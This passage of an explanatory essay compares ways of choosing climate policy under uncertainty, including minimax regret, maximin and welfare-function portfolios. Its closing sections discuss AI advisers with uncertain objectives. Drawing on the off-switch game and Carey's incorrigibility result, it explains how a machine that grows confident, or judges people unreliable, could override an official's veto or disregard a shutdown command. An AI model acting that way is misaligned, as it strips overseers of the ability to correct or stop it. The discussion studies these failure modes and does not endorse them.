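In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) applied minimax regret to a much larger set of assumptions. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%. For each of the 42 combinations, they found the path of emission cuts that would be best if that combination were right. They added a policy of no cuts, calculated the regret of all 43 policies under every combination, and picked the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

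They repeated this for nine settings of abatement cost and climate damage. The chosen policy always came from a discount rate of 2%. In seven of the nine, it also kept peak warming below 2 °C, whichever climate model was right.

The published regrets for the central setting show why the rule gives 2%. If the right rate is 1% and the climate is the most sensitive of the six, the chosen policy cuts too little and has a regret of 0.273. If the right rate is 4% and the climate is the least sensitive, it cuts too much and has a regret of 0.270. The rule balances the two errors, as it did for the three officials. With the same climate model, the maximum regret is 19 times as large for the policy best at 7% and about 160 times as large for doing nothing.

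High discount rates have almost no influence on this result. Deleting 5%, 6% and 7% from the published regrets doesn't change the choice, but deleting 1% moves it to a policy based on 3%. DeCanio and colleagues started their list at 1% because their model has no solution at a rate of zero. Their support for 2% therefore comes partly from a mathematical convenience and should not count as independent confirmation of the 2% that economists recommend.

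The same paper defends using regret for disagreements about values as well as facts. People with incompatible values might all accept the minimax policy because it limits how far the outcome falls short by anyone's standards. This is attractive, but it requires everyone to accept a common unit for regret. The paper uses present value, which makes the stakes largest for people with low discount rates.

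Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017), in *Climate Policies under Climate Model Uncertainty*, kept the objective fixed, with ρ at 1% and η at 2, and varied only the climate science. They combined one economic model with simplified climate components from DICE, PAGE and FUND, and with a fourth in which people have no effect on the climate. They included the fourth because some policymakers believe it, not because the evidence supports it. The table gives each policy's regret in units of welfare, which are comparable because every row uses the same objective.

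| Climate model that is right | DICE policy | PAGE policy | FUND policy | No carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 0 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.616 |
| PAGE | 0.042 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.185 |
| FUND | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.240 |
| No human influence | 0.273 | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 0.273 | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0.616 |

Minimax regret selects the PAGE policy, with an initial carbon price of $47 a tonne of carbon. Without the sceptical model, the largest regrets of the first three policies fall to 0.042, 0.054 and 0.039, and the rule selects the FUND policy, with an initial price of $51. A hypothesis can therefore change which policy is selected even if the policy it recommends never is. This gives anyone who can add an extreme view to the list some influence over the result, although here including the sceptical model changed the price by only $4.

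A more cautious rule, maximin, picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. It selected the DICE policy, at $76, because every policy has its worst outcome under the DICE component, which warms most. Minimax regret is less cautious because it doesn't count harm that no policy could have avoided.

In the largest study of this kind, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) found the best policy for each of 100 combinations of socio-economic scenarios, climate models, abatement costs and damage functions, then tested it in all the others. The minimax-regret policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, and peak warming averages 2.2 °C (range 1.8 to 2.6 °C). A policy that maximises average welfare, with all 100 combinations equally likely, reaches net zero nearly 30 years later.

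Emitting about 500 billion tonnes more carbon than is best causes roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting that much less. Regret is largest under damage functions in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

Aversion to regret may not explain the 30-year gap. Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero by 2050. But minimising average regret should lead to much the same policy as maximising average welfare, because the best attainable welfare doesn't depend on which policy is chosen. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the search, the limited set of 100 candidates or a change of units.

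Discounting plays only a small part in the study. The main runs use a ρ of 0.5% and an η of 1, and a check uses 1% and 1.5. Higher discounting generally weakened the policies, but the minimax policy was still strict and emitting too much still caused more regret than emitting too little. Rennels and colleagues expect that a high enough discount rate would reduce this asymmetry. Their result is strong evidence that uncertainty about damage favours early cuts for someone with fairly low discounting, but the evidence is weak for people who discount at 5% or more.

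### Keeping a short list

An adviser can leave the choice to the government and remove only the options that nobody should want. For the three officials, any cut between 5.2 and 37.0 units remains, because cutting more within that range pleases the official at 1% and displeases the one at 3%. All three would prefer a cut of 37 units to one of 50. The remaining options are called Pareto optimal, which means that no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

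JUSTICE, the framework that trains a separate policy for each of 100 sets of weights, applies this approach to climate policy. Palok Biswas and colleagues presented it in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It combines an integrated assessment model with several learning systems that represent different policy actors, and returns a set of Pareto-optimal policies. Policymakers can then compare the economic and climate results before they choose, without committing to one set of weights in advance. But a Pareto set can be very large and may contain policies that are best only under weights nobody would defend.

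Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, look for a much smaller set. They consider a family of social welfare functions called generalised means, which score the outcomes x₁ to x_N of N people or groups as

W = [(x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N]^(1/p)

When p is 1, W is the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian score. As p falls, worse-off people count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts. At p = 0, W is the geometric mean. If one person has 1 and another has 9, the score is 5 at p = 1, 3 at p = 0 and 1 in the limit. When the outcomes are amounts of consumption, p corresponds to 1 − η, where η is inequality aversion, so the family covers every value of η from zero upwards.

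The method builds a portfolio of policies in which at least one comes close to the best attainable score for every p. It works as follows:

1. Choose how close is close enough, such as 90% of the best attainable score.
2. Find the best policy for a very low p.
3. Raise p for as long as that policy is sure to stay close enough.
4. Find the best policy for the p reached, add it to the portfolio, and repeat until p reaches 1.

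Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio stays small unless the possible rewards differ enormously or it must achieve very nearly 100% of the best score. In their experiments it never needed more than ten policies. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers and must decide which of them should also get a call from a health worker. A single policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best score for every p tested, two policies 98.2%, and seven practically 100%. In a simulation of disaster relief, one policy achieved only 70.6%, but four achieved 99.8%.

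These percentages are relative to the best policy in a fixed set that the researchers had already trained, so a better policy outside the set could lower them. Training also adds noise. In a simulated taxi service, a portfolio of three policies achieved 97%, but a portfolio of eight achieved only 87%, below the target of 90%.

The same idea works for discount rates. In the abatement model, a choice of three cuts (25.3, 13.1 and 6.8 units) is enough to give every planner with a rate between 1% and 3% an option that achieves at least 90% of the attainable gain. The best single cut guarantees only 43%. The method compares each policy with the best score under the same objective, so it doesn't have to weigh one official's dollars against another's.

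Someone still has to choose a policy from the portfolio. The charity's staff can see how each policy affects women of different ages and levels of education, and those effects are probably easier to discuss than a value of p. For the three officials, though, the portfolio replaces a dispute about discount rates with one about whether to cut 25 units or 7. The generalised means also treat everyone symmetrically, so a portfolio built on them alone doesn't cover disagreement about ρ.

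### Asking before acting

If the adviser gives the three rates equal probabilities and follows the averaging policy, its mean loss is $900. Learning the right rate before acting would remove that loss, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than $900. This is the basic argument for AI systems that treat their objective as uncertain.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies this to a written reward. Because designers write and test a reward for particular situations, the system treats it as evidence about what they want instead of a complete statement of it. The system considers many possible true rewards and gives more probability to the ones for which the written reward would have produced good behaviour in those situations. In new situations, it plans cautiously across the rewards that remain plausible. In one experiment, designers wrote a reward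 for a robot crossing grass and dirt, with no lava in the training maps. When lava appeared later, a robot that took the reward literally crossed it, while one that used inverse reward design went around it.

A discount rate could be misleading in the same way. Suppose officials write a rate of 2% into an objective and test it on projects that pay off within ten years. For these projects, using 2% in the abatement model when the right rate is 1% or 3% loses only about 1% of the attainable gain, so the tests would look equally good at all three rates. A system that used inverse reward design would still be uncertain about the rate when evaluating a project whose benefits are a century away, so it would have a reason to ask the officials.

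*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, introduced assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what it is. Learning the reward is therefore part of the machine's task. The machine does best by watching, asking and sometimes waiting, because the person's actions carry information about the reward. A companion paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), shows that a machine uncertain about the reward should let a person stop it, provided the person reliably stops only harmful actions.

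The abatement case shows how much depends on that proviso. Suppose an adviser proposes the averaged cut of 18.7 units to an official who knows the right rate and can only approve or veto the proposal. She approves it if the rate is 1% or 2% and vetoes it if the rate is 3%. The mean gain is $1,741 if the adviser acts alone and $1,998 if it lets her decide. But a wrong veto is costly when the right rate is 1%, and if she makes the wrong decision more than about 11% of the time, the expected gain is higher if the adviser ignores her. In these models, the machine defers because it believes people know better, so it has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident or finds people less reliable. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine with a faulty model of the possible rewards may disregard a shutdown command for this reason.

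Policy advice violates the assumption that there is a single person with a settled reward, because the three officials would give three different answers. The adviser could ask all of them and learn their discount rates exactly, but it would still have to combine the answers by averaging, minimax regret or a vote. It could instead defer to whichever official has legal authority. That would settle who decides, but her discount rate would be no better supported than the others'.

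The official may also be unable to judge the result. The robot's designer can see lava and say that the robot should avoid it, but the official can't see the damage that will occur in 2126. If the adviser treats her opinion about future generations as an observation of the true reward, it will become more confident with each question it asks her, without gaining any evidence about whether she is right.
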